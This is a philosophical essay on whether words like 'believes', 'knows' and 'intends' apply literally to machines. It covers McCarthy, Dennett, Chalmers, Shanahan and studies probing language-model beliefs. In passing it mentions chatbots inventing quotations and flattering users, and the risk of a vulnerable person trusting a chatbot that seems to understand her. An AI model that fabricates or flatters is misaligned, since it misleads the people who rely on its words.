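A metaphor can also become literal through frequent use. The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner call this the career of metaphor. When someone first said that her job was a jail, her listeners had to compare jobs with jails to find what they had in common. After many such remarks, "jail" can acquire a second sense, roughly any unpleasant situation that is hard to leave, and listeners can put the job directly into that category. In Bowdle and Gentner's experiments, people tended to prefer "is like" for new comparisons and were more willing to accept a plain "is" for familiar ones.

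Allott and Textor note that some dictionaries already list a sense of "complain" that applies to motors. They regard this use as a separate tradition that is still related to the original one.

A metaphor can become literal without any change in the machines. If people go on saying that robots believe things, dictionaries may one day list a sense of "believe" such as "to store information that guides behaviour". The engineers' report would then be literally true in this new sense. But this would support the technical view, not literalism. If belief in the human sense requires consciousness, a change in how people use the word will not give the robot that kind of belief.

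The jail example adds a complication, because the wider category includes real jails as well as bad jobs. A wider sense of "believes" could likewise include people, since Ana also stores information that guides her behaviour. "Ana and the robot both believe that aisle 7 is blocked" would then be literally true, with "believe" meaning the same for both. A literalist would ask whether Ana's friends mean anything more than this when they say that she believes something. If they have always meant only that she stores such information, the engineers weren't using a metaphor.

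Kūlis thinks a metaphor depends on a difference between the things it compares and would stop being a metaphor if they turned out to be identical. But he also says that an android with every human trait "remains a metaphor for humanity". This confuses the android, which isn't a figure of speech, with a description of it. If a machine had every human trait, including the ability to believe things, "it believes" would be true of it in the ordinary sense.

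### Evidence about what speakers mean

Pereira and Moura searched the web for Portuguese sentences that apply mental verbs to machines. Of the 51 examples they found, 17 use "think", 7 use "decide", and 13 use one of three verbs for going mad. They set aside three examples as fiction and three more about whether machines can think. They concluded that the rest can be roughly paraphrased to mean either that the machine is working, properly or badly, or that it is processing information.

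These paraphrases often omit the point of the original sentence. One person wrote that a car "thinks" it is running on petrol, and another that an autopilot thought the pilot wanted to turn left and tried to help. The paraphrase "The car is processing information" omits what the car has got wrong. Pereira and Moura accept that their paraphrases are only approximate, because they think nobody can paraphrase a metaphor completely.

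They also noticed that writers put a verb in quotation marks only when the machine was a computer. They suggest that writers do this to show they don't mean the verb literally, since some people believe computers can think, whereas everyone knows cars can't. This is plausible, but it rests on only five examples. In one of them, "invented" has quotation marks when the subject is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but not when it is the machine.

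The study provides little evidence about "believes" in particular. The verb appears in only one example, from a role-playing game in which a computer believes that communists have infiltrated the population. Pereira and Moura also set out to collect metaphors, so they largely assumed that the speakers weren't being literal.

Noh (2023), in *Interpreting ordinary uses of psychological and moral terms in the AI domain*, asks whether ordinary speakers mean such words literally, and tests three nonliteral accounts against other researchers' experiments.

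- On the technical account, speakers deliberately express a technical concept. By "the robot feels pain" they mean that its program will make it behave as if it were in pain.
- On the habit account, they unthinkingly follow social habits.
- On the emotion account, they express their own sympathy for the robot.

Noh accepts the emotion account for emotion words but rejects all three accounts for "believe", "know" and "decide", and concludes that people use these words for robots with much the same meaning as for humans. Noh stresses that this conclusion is about what speakers mean and leaves open whether any robot actually believes or decides anything.

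In one of the experiments, by Serena Marchesi and colleagues, people looked at pictures of a humanoid robot called iCub and moved a slider towards the more plausible of two descriptions, such as "iCub classifies cubes by color" and "iCub would like to keep this cube". People leaned somewhat towards the mechanical descriptions, but nearly half favoured the mental ones. This shows that many people find mental descriptions natural, but they may not take them literally, just as a driver might prefer "the engine is sulking" to a dull description of the fuel system.

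Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart provide better evidence against the habit account. They found that whether people said a robot "knew" something was related to what those people understood about its cognitive abilities. People who were only following a habit would be less likely to make such distinctions.

Noh's list leaves out metaphor. Noh says the three accounts cover every plausible non-literal interpretation encountered so far, yet someone who uses a metaphor needn't have a technical concept, be following a habit or feel any sympathy. Rejecting the three accounts therefore doesn't show that people speak literally. The emotion account also seems to confuse why people say something with what they mean by it. Feeling sorry for a robot may lead a child to say that it is sad, but she is describing the robot rather than herself.

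Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University and their colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for mental verbs such as "needs", "learns" and "understands" paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". Draisey (2026) reports in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* that they found such pairs less often than they expected. The pairs they did find didn't always treat the technology as a person. In "AI means fewer jobs", for example, "means" doesn't describe a mental state.

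*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* classified whole articles and found that 45.5 per cent of those on language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 per cent did so in explicitly mental terms. Journalists evidently find it easier to write that a model does things than that it thinks.

These studies suggest that mental language about AI is less common in the news than its critics fear. But journalists often follow style guides, so the results may not apply to how engineers or users talk. Counting words also doesn't show whether the writers were using metaphors, since "ChatGPT knows" looks the same whether it is meant literally or metaphorically.

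Some speakers may even benefit from leaving this unclear. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) distinguishes the ordinary flexibility of words from its strategic use, in which people who write about AI exploit the overlap between a word's everyday and technical senses. It discusses "agent", "hallucination" and "reasoning", among other terms. Suppose a firm advertises a robot that "believes", then tells a disappointed customer that the word only referred to an entry in the robot's map. Asking the firm what it meant won't tell us much, because it will give the meaning that is easiest to defend, whatever it wanted customers to think.

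## Definitions of belief and intention written for machines

When usage doesn't settle a question, people often try to settle it with a definition. The engineers could specify exactly what a machine must do to count as believing something, then check whether their robot does it. Any such definition raises a dilemma about consciousness.

If the definition requires a believer to be conscious, the engineers can't tell whether the robot believes that aisle 7 is blocked, because no entry in its memory shows whether it is conscious. They can apply a definition without this requirement in minutes, but a critic will say that they have defined something else and called it "belief".

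A definition that requires consciousness is useful when nobody disputes whether the subject is conscious. It implies, for example, that the warehouse robot has no beliefs. But it can't settle whether a machine has beliefs when people disagree about its consciousness, as they do with chatbots, and those are the machines for which we most need a definition.

Leaving consciousness out of the definition would change the meaning of "picturing", but apparently not of "believes". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It argues that ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to them, because we can understand those states without assuming much about the ultimate nature of minds. It advises more caution about attributing consciousness to them.

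So the dilemma is less serious for "believes" than it first appears, though a definition can still leave out something else that matters.

### What a definition has to preserve

A definition must at least be coherent. It would contradict itself if it defined believing as unconscious storage and also required believers to be consciously aware of what they store. It must also distinguish things that have the defined state from things that don't. If everything that moves counts as having beliefs, engineers tell nobody anything new by saying that their robot has one.

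It is hard to define belief for machines in a way that preserves the inferences people draw from the ordinary word. A definition that doesn't help us predict what someone will do, explain what they did or correct their mistakes isn't a definition of belief. If it supports only some of the usual inferences, its author should say which ones are missing.

Finally, anyone who redefines a word may not go back to its everyday sense without saying so. Suppose the firm defines "knows" as "has stored". It can then truly say that its robot knew the floor was wet. But if its lawyer argues that the robot is partly to blame for a customer's fall because it knew, his conclusion follows only if "knew" means what it means when we say it of a person.

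### McCarthy's thermostat

The best-known early attempt is by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". He separately calls the ascription useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

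He ascribes mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine has a mind. In his view, a machine can have beliefs without love, hate or a sense of humour, and he refuses to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". He therefore excludes the demand that a believer must also feel something, without arguing against it.

McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. He admits that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

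McCarthy doubts that any formula could tell us directly what any machine in any surroundings believes. He proposes a standard for judging whole *assignments* of beliefs instead. An assignment B pairs each state *s* of a machine with the sentences *p* that the machine believes in that state. We then say:

The machine believes that *p* in state *s* if and only if B(*s*, *p*) holds for every reasonably good assignment B.

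He calls this a second-order structural definition. It is structural because it concerns the machine's internal states as well as its behaviour, and second-order because it sets a test for assignments, which in turn deal with those states. The sentences are in our language, and the machine doesn't have to store or understand them. His main criteria for a good assignment apply to the two machines as follows.

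| A good assignment makes it true that... | Thermostat | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| the machine believes obvious consequences of its beliefs | It does no reasoning | With aisle 7 blocked, the planner treats every route through it as unavailable |
| beliefs change for good reasons | They change with the temperature | They change when the robot scans an aisle or another robot sends a code |
| beliefs are consistent | It is in only one of its three states at a time | Each aisle has one status at a time |
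| the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | It turns on the heat when the room is too cold | It takes the shortest route that it lists as open |
| the machine believes what it asserts | It sends only commands | Its codes match its map |
| the machine has no more beliefs than its behaviour requires | It has three possible beliefs | It has one for each aisle, and a few about its route |

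McCarthy's definition distinguishes things that have beliefs from things that don't. Its preference for few beliefs means that a stone has none, since a stone does nothing that a belief would help to explain. McCarthy adds that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to a car, although a car is more complicated than a thermostat.

The criteria also help to decide *what* the robot believes. The engineers' assignment needs only one belief to explain why the robot avoided aisle 7, that the aisle was blocked, and that belief was false. Someone might suggest instead that the robot believed only that there was a surface across the aisle. That belief would be true, since the plastic film was a surface, but to explain why the robot avoided the aisle we would need a second belief, that it can't drive through surfaces.

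The thermostat is a weaker example of a machine with beliefs than McCarthy suggests. He compares finding a machine's beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but we almost never find two unless the message is very short. A thermostat has only three states, so it is like a very short message. Suppose one hangs beside a draughty window. We could say that it wrongly believes the room is too cold, or that it rightly believes the air by the window is too cold, and either belief explains why it turns on the heat. Since a belief counts only if every good assignment includes it, the thermostat may have no definite belief about the room. The robot's map is like a longer message. If we reinterpreted its entry for aisle 7 as an entry for aisle 9, we would soon see the robot drive down an aisle that it supposedly believed was blocked.

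The thermostat also doesn't clearly meet McCarthy's own condition about information. If Ana believes that the room is too cold, we expect her to know what cold is, and perhaps to fetch a jumper. McCarthy says that we needn't credit the thermostat with understanding "too cold". He could reply that we expect Ana to fetch the jumper because of her other beliefs, such as where she keeps it. That would explain the jumper, but it is less clear that she could believe the room is too cold without any idea what cold is.

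McCarthy's definition of belief therefore handles the dilemma fairly well, because it leaves out only what "believes" doesn't seem to imply. The critic has a better case against his account of awareness, which he also explains as believing certain sentences. A machine could store the sentence "my battery is low" and use it in all the right ways without experiencing anything, so McCarthy is using "aware" in a different sense from people who ask whether a machine is aware of anything.

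His most convincing examples involve repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, because the fault was a stuck valve. Jessica Hullman, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers, we will find*, thinks that his later defence, written in 1983, mostly shows the value of this kind of debugging, where there is little risk of mistaking the program for a person. She says that people are bad at noticing when they slip from reasoning "as if" to projecting. If a suicidal person confides in a chatbot that talks as though it understands her situation, assuming that it does may harm her.

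### Intending to go by aisle 9

McCarthy would like to call a machine's action deliberate if different intentions would have led to a different action. But it isn't obvious what else would have changed along with the intentions. Suppose that *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), where *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1. "If *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true if *y* and *z* stay at 1. In the real world, though, whatever changed *x* might also have changed *y*.

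His solution is to define such concepts within an *approximate theory*, a simplified description in which we can change one quantity and leave the others alone. For example, two ski instructors might disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees. Because they share a theory of skiing, they can settle it by watching a film of the fall, without working out how the world would have had to be different for the pupil to bend his knees.

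The quantities in the engineers' theory of their robot are the map, the destination and the stored route. If we change only the stored route, replacing aisle 9 with aisle 10, the robot drives down aisle 10. So it went by aisle 9 deliberately, in McCarthy's sense.

McCarthy suggests the axiom that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. This counts too many cases as intention. Ana may be sure that she will eat the last biscuit, know that she could leave it alone, and still intend not to eat it. McCarthy mentions that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted to add a commitment to doing the action one way or another, which Ana lacks. The robot has something closer to a commitment, because it keeps to its stored route until its map changes. Neither the axiom nor Armstrong's addition mentions consciousness, so, as with belief, the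 definition changes the concept only if "intends" already implied consciousness.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, bases his definition on prediction rather than on criteria for particular beliefs. He describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we trace the electricity through its circuits, which would take far too long. From the *design stance*, we follow its program and assume that every part works, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for this. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and predict that it will make the best move. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict from the intentional stance.

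In this paper Dennett says that we can call what we ascribe to the computer "beliefs", "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" without changing our predictions. He doesn't claim that intentional systems really have beliefs, and he avoids the dilemma because he isn't defining belief. The dilemma does apply to *interpretivism*, the stronger view that having beliefs just *is* being interpretable in this way.

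The usual objection is that this counts too many things as believers. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly argues that interpretivism ascribes mental states too freely to artificial systems. Dennett considered the objection himself in a 1981 essay, using the example of a lectern. We can predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of things and believes it is there already. He replied that talking about the lectern's beliefs doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. He did count thermostats as believers, at the bottom of a scale with no sharp line between them and us.

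This reply excludes the lectern, but it seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. An engineer with the program open can predict the robot's route without mentioning beliefs, while the night porter can't. Yet the engineer's leaving doesn't change whether the robot has a belief. Dennett later answered that someone who predicted every movement from physics would still miss a real pattern. The robot avoids aisle 7 whether the scanner has detected plastic film, a pallet or a parked trolley. "It believes that the aisle is blocked" describes what these cases have in common, which doesn't depend on who is watching.

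McCarthy agrees with Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs, but thinks Dennett credits chess programs with too much. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions and almost none about chess in general. None could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it, and this limitation accounted for many of their mistakes. An opponent who assumed that the machine would play the best move would have missed the limitation, which is a good reason to ask about beliefs one at a time, as McCarthy does.

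### Has the definition changed the subject?

Even if all these definitions depart somewhat from ordinary usage, Rudolf Carnap, whose views McCarthy thought among the closest to his own, wouldn't have objected. Carnap recommended *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other aims allow, but it needn't match the old one in every case. For example, people once called whales fish, and zoologists did well to adopt a concept of fish that excludes them.

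P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication doesn't solve philosophical problems about the old concept. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocket knife, handy for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool.

Which of them is right depends on what we want to know. An engineer who asks why the robot took the long way round can use any definition that gives the right prediction. A visitor who asks whether the robot *really* believes anything wants to know whether it has what Ana has, and he can't learn that from a definition written only for robots. If "believes" means "has a map entry that steers the planner", for example, Ana believes nothing. McCarthy's criteria are less open to Strawson's objection because he means them to cover people,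 dogs and corporations as well as machines. If they correctly identify people's beliefs, we have some reason to trust them about the robot.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, argued in 1985 that our existing words may be inadequate for describing machines. A machine can have some of the features that occur together in human understanding and lack others, and English has no established words for most of these combinations. He therefore thought that the argument over whether a machine *really* understands is about definitions, although he allowed that an ethical question remains.

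Something similar has happened to "mother". Until doctors could transfer embryos, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic parent. Once these could be two different women, it was no longer enough to ask which was the mother, and people began to say "genetic mother" and "birth mother". The question about the robot might likewise be replaced by several others, such as whether the robot stores information, can correct that information and can give reasons.

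New words don't necessarily end the argument. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical dialogue, a speaker offers one substitute after another for a model's "beliefs". When she tries "probability distribution", somebody objects that the numbers may not behave like real probabilities. The audience asks what "belief-like representation" means, and rejects "risk representations" because models don't feel things. Sloman's suggestion may still be the best one for the thermostat, since we can say all we need to about it without the word "believes". It is less attractive for the robot, because so many of the usual inferences still work there.

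### Conditions for language models

Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, have made these questions practical. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that something inside a model must meet to count as a belief-like representation. It can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

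- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it is roughly consistent, gives the same verdict on different wordings of the same claim, and covers combinations of claims joined by words like "and" and "not".
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

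Economists usually learn what a person believes by offering her bets for real money. This doesn't work on a model, which can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. Partly for this reason, researchers look inside the model instead. They can read all the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and they train a *probe*, a small separate program, to detect from these numbers whether the model is processing a true sentence or a false one.

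Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that two other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negative sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. A probe with coherent results could also be tracking what most people in the West believe, which could be just as coherent as what the model believes.

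Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

The warehouse robot meets most of these conditions. Its map is usually accurate and works the same way for every aisle, and changing an entry changes the route. But it does badly on combinations. If another robot reported that either aisle 7 or aisle 9 was blocked, but not which one, the warehouse robot would have nowhere to store this.

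Uniformity seems less relevant to what belief is. Ana may well store facts about cities and facts about numbers differently, but nobody would conclude from this that she has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition pragmatic because it ensures that researchers can find a model's beliefs in new areas. They also report weak evidence against uniformity: the direction that represents truth in a model's internal numbers can differ between positive and negative sentences about cities.

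The four conditions don't mention consciousness. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that a representation meeting them could fruitfully play the role of belief in a language model, which is close to what Carnap asked of an explication. They don't claim that any model has such a representation.

### Tests in 2026

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell what a probe detects. Its truth probes scored 0.92 for one model and 0.99 for another at ranking true sentences above false ones on new factual sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the paper warns that such probes may respond to how coherent or likely a sentence is rather than to what the model believes. They may also measure something else when applied to plausible falsehoods that people of another era believed.

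Other researchers test whether a model uses the beliefs it states by comparing them with its decisions. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask for a model's beliefs and its decisions in separate conversations, so that neither answer can influence the other.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) extend this approach to many kinds of answer. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked sixteen questions about each case, requesting a probability in one, a likelihood rating on a five-point scale in two, and a yes-or-no decision in thirteen.

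They then assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers. For each decision, they supposed that

logit(chance of "yes") = α + β logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), and α and β are constants that they estimate for each question. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, for instance, a model says yes half the time when *z* is one third, 80 per cent of the time when *z* is one half, and 20 per cent of the time when *z* is one fifth. If the model's answers hang together as a believer's should, we can estimate *z* from some of them and predict the rest.

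For the strongest models, the predictions put two cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weak models. For the strongest models, the answer to the plain question about probability was more than 90 per cent as predictive as all the other answers together.

The strongest models' decisions also changed little when the same problem was worded differently. Suppose a model should recommend a test whenever the chance of disease is above one third. Researchers can state that threshold, say that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. All three call for the same decisions from anyone who wants the best result on average, but weaker models were often more reluctant when the decision was a bet.

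These results suggest that talk of belief can help predict what language models do, at least for the strong models and for questions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge earlier studies in which models' stated beliefs didn't match their actions, and they found such mismatches in weaker models too.

But passing the test isn't enough for belief. Someone could write a short program that computes a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then answers all sixteen questions from that score. That single number would predict the program's answers perfectly, but few people would say the program believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They avoid the dilemma by claiming only that "belief" is a useful description.

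### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers introduces a separate word for this more modest claim. A system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour makes it interpretable, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as believing that *p*. Interpretivists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new word. He leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs also has beliefs, or is conscious.

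This is the clearest way out of the dilemma. Chalmers doesn't change the meaning of "belief", because he defines only "quasi-belief". With his definition, the engineers can say that the robot quasi-believes aisle 7 is blocked, but this doesn't show whether their report that it believes so is true.

Congdon (2025) writes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that, by Chalmers's standard, we could say that even ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, quasi-desired to know more about the person typing. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in more than degree, and thinks that philosophers must eventually find out whether a model has "a quasi-belief or an actual belief".

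The "or" is misleading, because someone can have both a belief and a quasi-belief. Ana has the belief that the shop is shut, and she also has the quasi-belief because she acts like someone who believes it. The prefix makes it easy to read "quasi-belief" as "something that isn't really a belief", which would settle the question that Chalmers meant to leave open.

A person can nevertheless have a belief without the corresponding quasi-belief. A completely paralysed patient may believe that a visitor is in the room, although nothing in his behaviour allows anyone to interpret him as believing it. So even for human beings, "quasi-belief" can't just be a more cautious name for belief.

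## Language models: machines built from human discourse

Chalmers coined "quasi-belief" with language models in mind, and these models raise a problem that the warehouse robot doesn't. The robot can't tell anyone what it thinks or why, so it seems to take no part in the practice of using "believes" and "intends". The argument that mental words belong to human discourse relied on this for its third premise, that applying such a word to a machine involves none of what people do with the word among themselves. But developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, full of avowals and excuses, and the resulting chatbots produce their own avowals and excuses in conversation with people.

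The same training makes a chatbot's words weak evidence about its mind. The phrase "I believe" occurs many times in its training text, and the chatbot might repeat it whether or not it believes anything. The robot, by contrast, isn't copying anybody when it drives round aisle 7.

Using ordinary verbs of speech for a language model can prejudge whether it is an agent. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as one. From here on, "replied" and "wrote" mean only that a system produced the words.

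### Models, chat systems and agents

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. After "The country to the south of Rwanda is", it might give "Burundi" 92 per cent and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens.

To turn a language model into a chat system, engineers put it inside two loops. In the inner loop, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates these replies with the user's messages. The program may also place a hidden introduction before the first message that presents the text as a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI, because a question is more likely to be followed by an answer in such a script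 than when it appears alone. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its replies.

In an agent, another program carries out some of what the model writes, such as a command to search the web, and adds the result to the text. So someone who asks whether "the model" believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda could be asking about the function, the chat system or the agent, and the answers may differ.

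### Bob and BOT

Shanahan built his 2022 paper around two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system based on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might then say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in both cases.

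Bob understands that a person has asked him a question and that his answer will affect what she believes. He means to tell her a fact. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask somebody else or argue the point. BOT does not intend to communicate and has no idea that there is anyone to communicate with. Shanahan accepts Alice's remark as a casual way of talking but denies that BOT really knows.

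He argues that the model itself can at most know that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. In the same way, it "knows" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be known. He thinks it makes sense to say that the whole system built on the model has beliefs, but that this is false of BOT, which "cannot participate fully in the human language game of truth" because it doesn't inhabit the world we share.

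The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word isn't the same as knowing a fact. But a system might still predict words *by* knowing facts, as a history student can complete "The Battle of Hastings took place in" because she knows the date. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model's behaviour changed. So a system can learn to predict sequences by keeping track of what they are about, though a game board is much simpler than the world.

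In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he says language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" about what they say, even where it would be if a person said the same thing. Many readers had taken him to mean that a chatbot is *just* a predictor of tokens and therefore can't have beliefs, a reading he rejects. He is asking how to use a word, and he distrusts claims about what a thing "really is".

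He is cautious because he thinks belief is bound up with behaviour. He imagines someone asking whether a pot is full of water, and another person walking over, looking in and reporting back. He calls scenes like this, in which people find something out and adjust what they do and say, the original home of "belief". BOT can't look in the pot. Systems that accept images come a little closer, systems that fetch web pages or run code come closer still, and a system that controls a robot's body comes closest. He thinks that at each step we need fewer caveats when we say the system believes something.

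The warehouse robot is hard to place on this scale because it can look to see whether an aisle is clear and change its route, but it can't hold a conversation. BOT can converse but has no way to check what it says. If having beliefs depends on being able to find things out, the robot has the better claim to them, although hardly anyone would say so after talking to BOT. An agent that can open files passes a version of Shanahan's test, because when someone asks whether a file is empty, it can open the file and correct what it said earlier. His 2022 verdict on BOT therefore doesn't apply to the agents people use now.

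Shanahan doesn't say what changes as the need for caveats lessens. "It believes the file is empty" might become true in the ordinary sense or only less misleading, so a literalist and a defender of the metaphor view could both accept his scale.

### Words with meaning but no mind behind them

If BOT believes nothing, its sentence "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda" may not state anything, even though it looks like a true statement. Many philosophers of language hold that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if somebody intends to communicate something with them. For example, an ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls on a beach hasn't said anything about Nero.

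Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a chatbot isn't like the ant, even if it has no mental states. Philosophers have separate theories of how mental states get their content and how words get theirs. Grindrod thinks it implausible that language models meet the conditions for mental content, but argues that they can meet those for words, because words depend on a language that already exists. On Gareth Evans's account, for example, some people establish the use of a name through their dealings with the person who bears it, and others pick it up from them. A stranger who has overheard Ana's friends can therefore refer to her by name. A chatbot could do that too, though it couldn't have helped establish the name's use as her friends did.

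Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots' words have their ordinary meanings, and call meaning "a low bar". They argue that these meanings rest on the same social conventions and mechanical processes that human speech depends on. They also point out that critics who complain that a chatbot invented a quotation or flattered a user must already take its sentences to mean what they normally mean.

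Freire and colleagues reply to Grindrod that even if a theory of this kind is correct and fits language models, it can't justify attributing mental properties to them, because it doesn't tell us whether they do anything intentionally. This is true, but Grindrod was asking only about the words. The warning is more useful to someone who moves from "its answer means that Burundi is south of Rwanda" to "it *meant* that Burundi is south of Rwanda".

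In *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, Mollema (2024) argues that chatbots are language users in Wittgenstein's sense because they make moves in activities such as online chat. But Mollema thinks we should resist the temptation to ascribe psychological predicates to them. Mollema compares chatbots to the "literature machine" imagined by the novelist Italo Calvino, which combines words until a human reader finds some combination meaningful. When people hear language like their own, they infer that whatever produced it has a similar life. On this view, psychological predicates would make sense only for an artificial form of life that maintained itself and could die.

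The two halves of this position don't fit together well, because Mollema also holds that any meaningful use of language presupposes self-maintenance, which would mean that chatbots don't use language at all. It would be better to drop that claim and keep the concession, which Grindrod's arguments support. The resulting view is close to Long's view that a mind needs something at stake. Both are more persuasive about love and fear than about believing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

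Mollema quotes the philosopher Martin Stokhof, who suggests instead that treating AI as intelligent is a matter of attitude, and that people who grow up with AI as they grow up with other people will have the same attitude to both. Like Putnam's view that robots call for a decision, this may describe how people will come to speak, but a whole generation could share an attitude to chatbots and be wrong about what the chatbots believe.

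### Going the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the most ambitious literalist view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They deny that "ChatGPT understands questions" is metaphor, loose talk or pretence. They set consciousness aside, partly because they doubt that the word picks out a single thing. They don't claim that ChatGPT is exactly like us, and accept, for example, that it is never literally hungry.

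They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them, and infer the rest of a mind from it. They argue that if we can rely on something to give the right answers to many different questions about a subject, it knows things about that subject, and that anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, they say, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals.

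They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of having beliefs, not that it *constitutes* having them, so they say that their view isn't functionalism. They therefore aren't troubled by imaginary systems that behave like us but have no minds. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible.

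To defend the observation, they argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. We rarely think that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one, and they would put our success rate well above 99 per cent. ELIZA is no exception, in their view, because it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences and asked to talk in person.

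But nobody had trained the refrigerators on human conversation, so our success with ordinary objects is little guide to a system whose developers trained it to produce the kind of conversation we treat as evidence of a mind. Freire and colleagues similarly suggest that longer and more convincing conversations might only strengthen the illusion that ELIZA produced. Cappelen and Dever ask for a specific reason to distrust the evidence, and the training is one. If we found Jones holding a knife over a body on a film set, he might still be a murderer, but we would want to check whether the person was really dead.

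The link between answering and knowing is also doubtful. A pocket calculator reliably and correctly answers a variety of questions about arithmetic. If it therefore knows arithmetic, as Hauser might accept, the conclusion about ChatGPT is less exciting than it sounds. If it doesn't really answer questions, answering requires more than producing the right words, and we can't tell just by looking whether ChatGPT does it.

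Cappelen and Dever imagine a critic, Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They object that his denial makes Claude's success look like a fluke. But a calculator's correct answers aren't flukes either, and we can explain them by its design without crediting it with knowledge.

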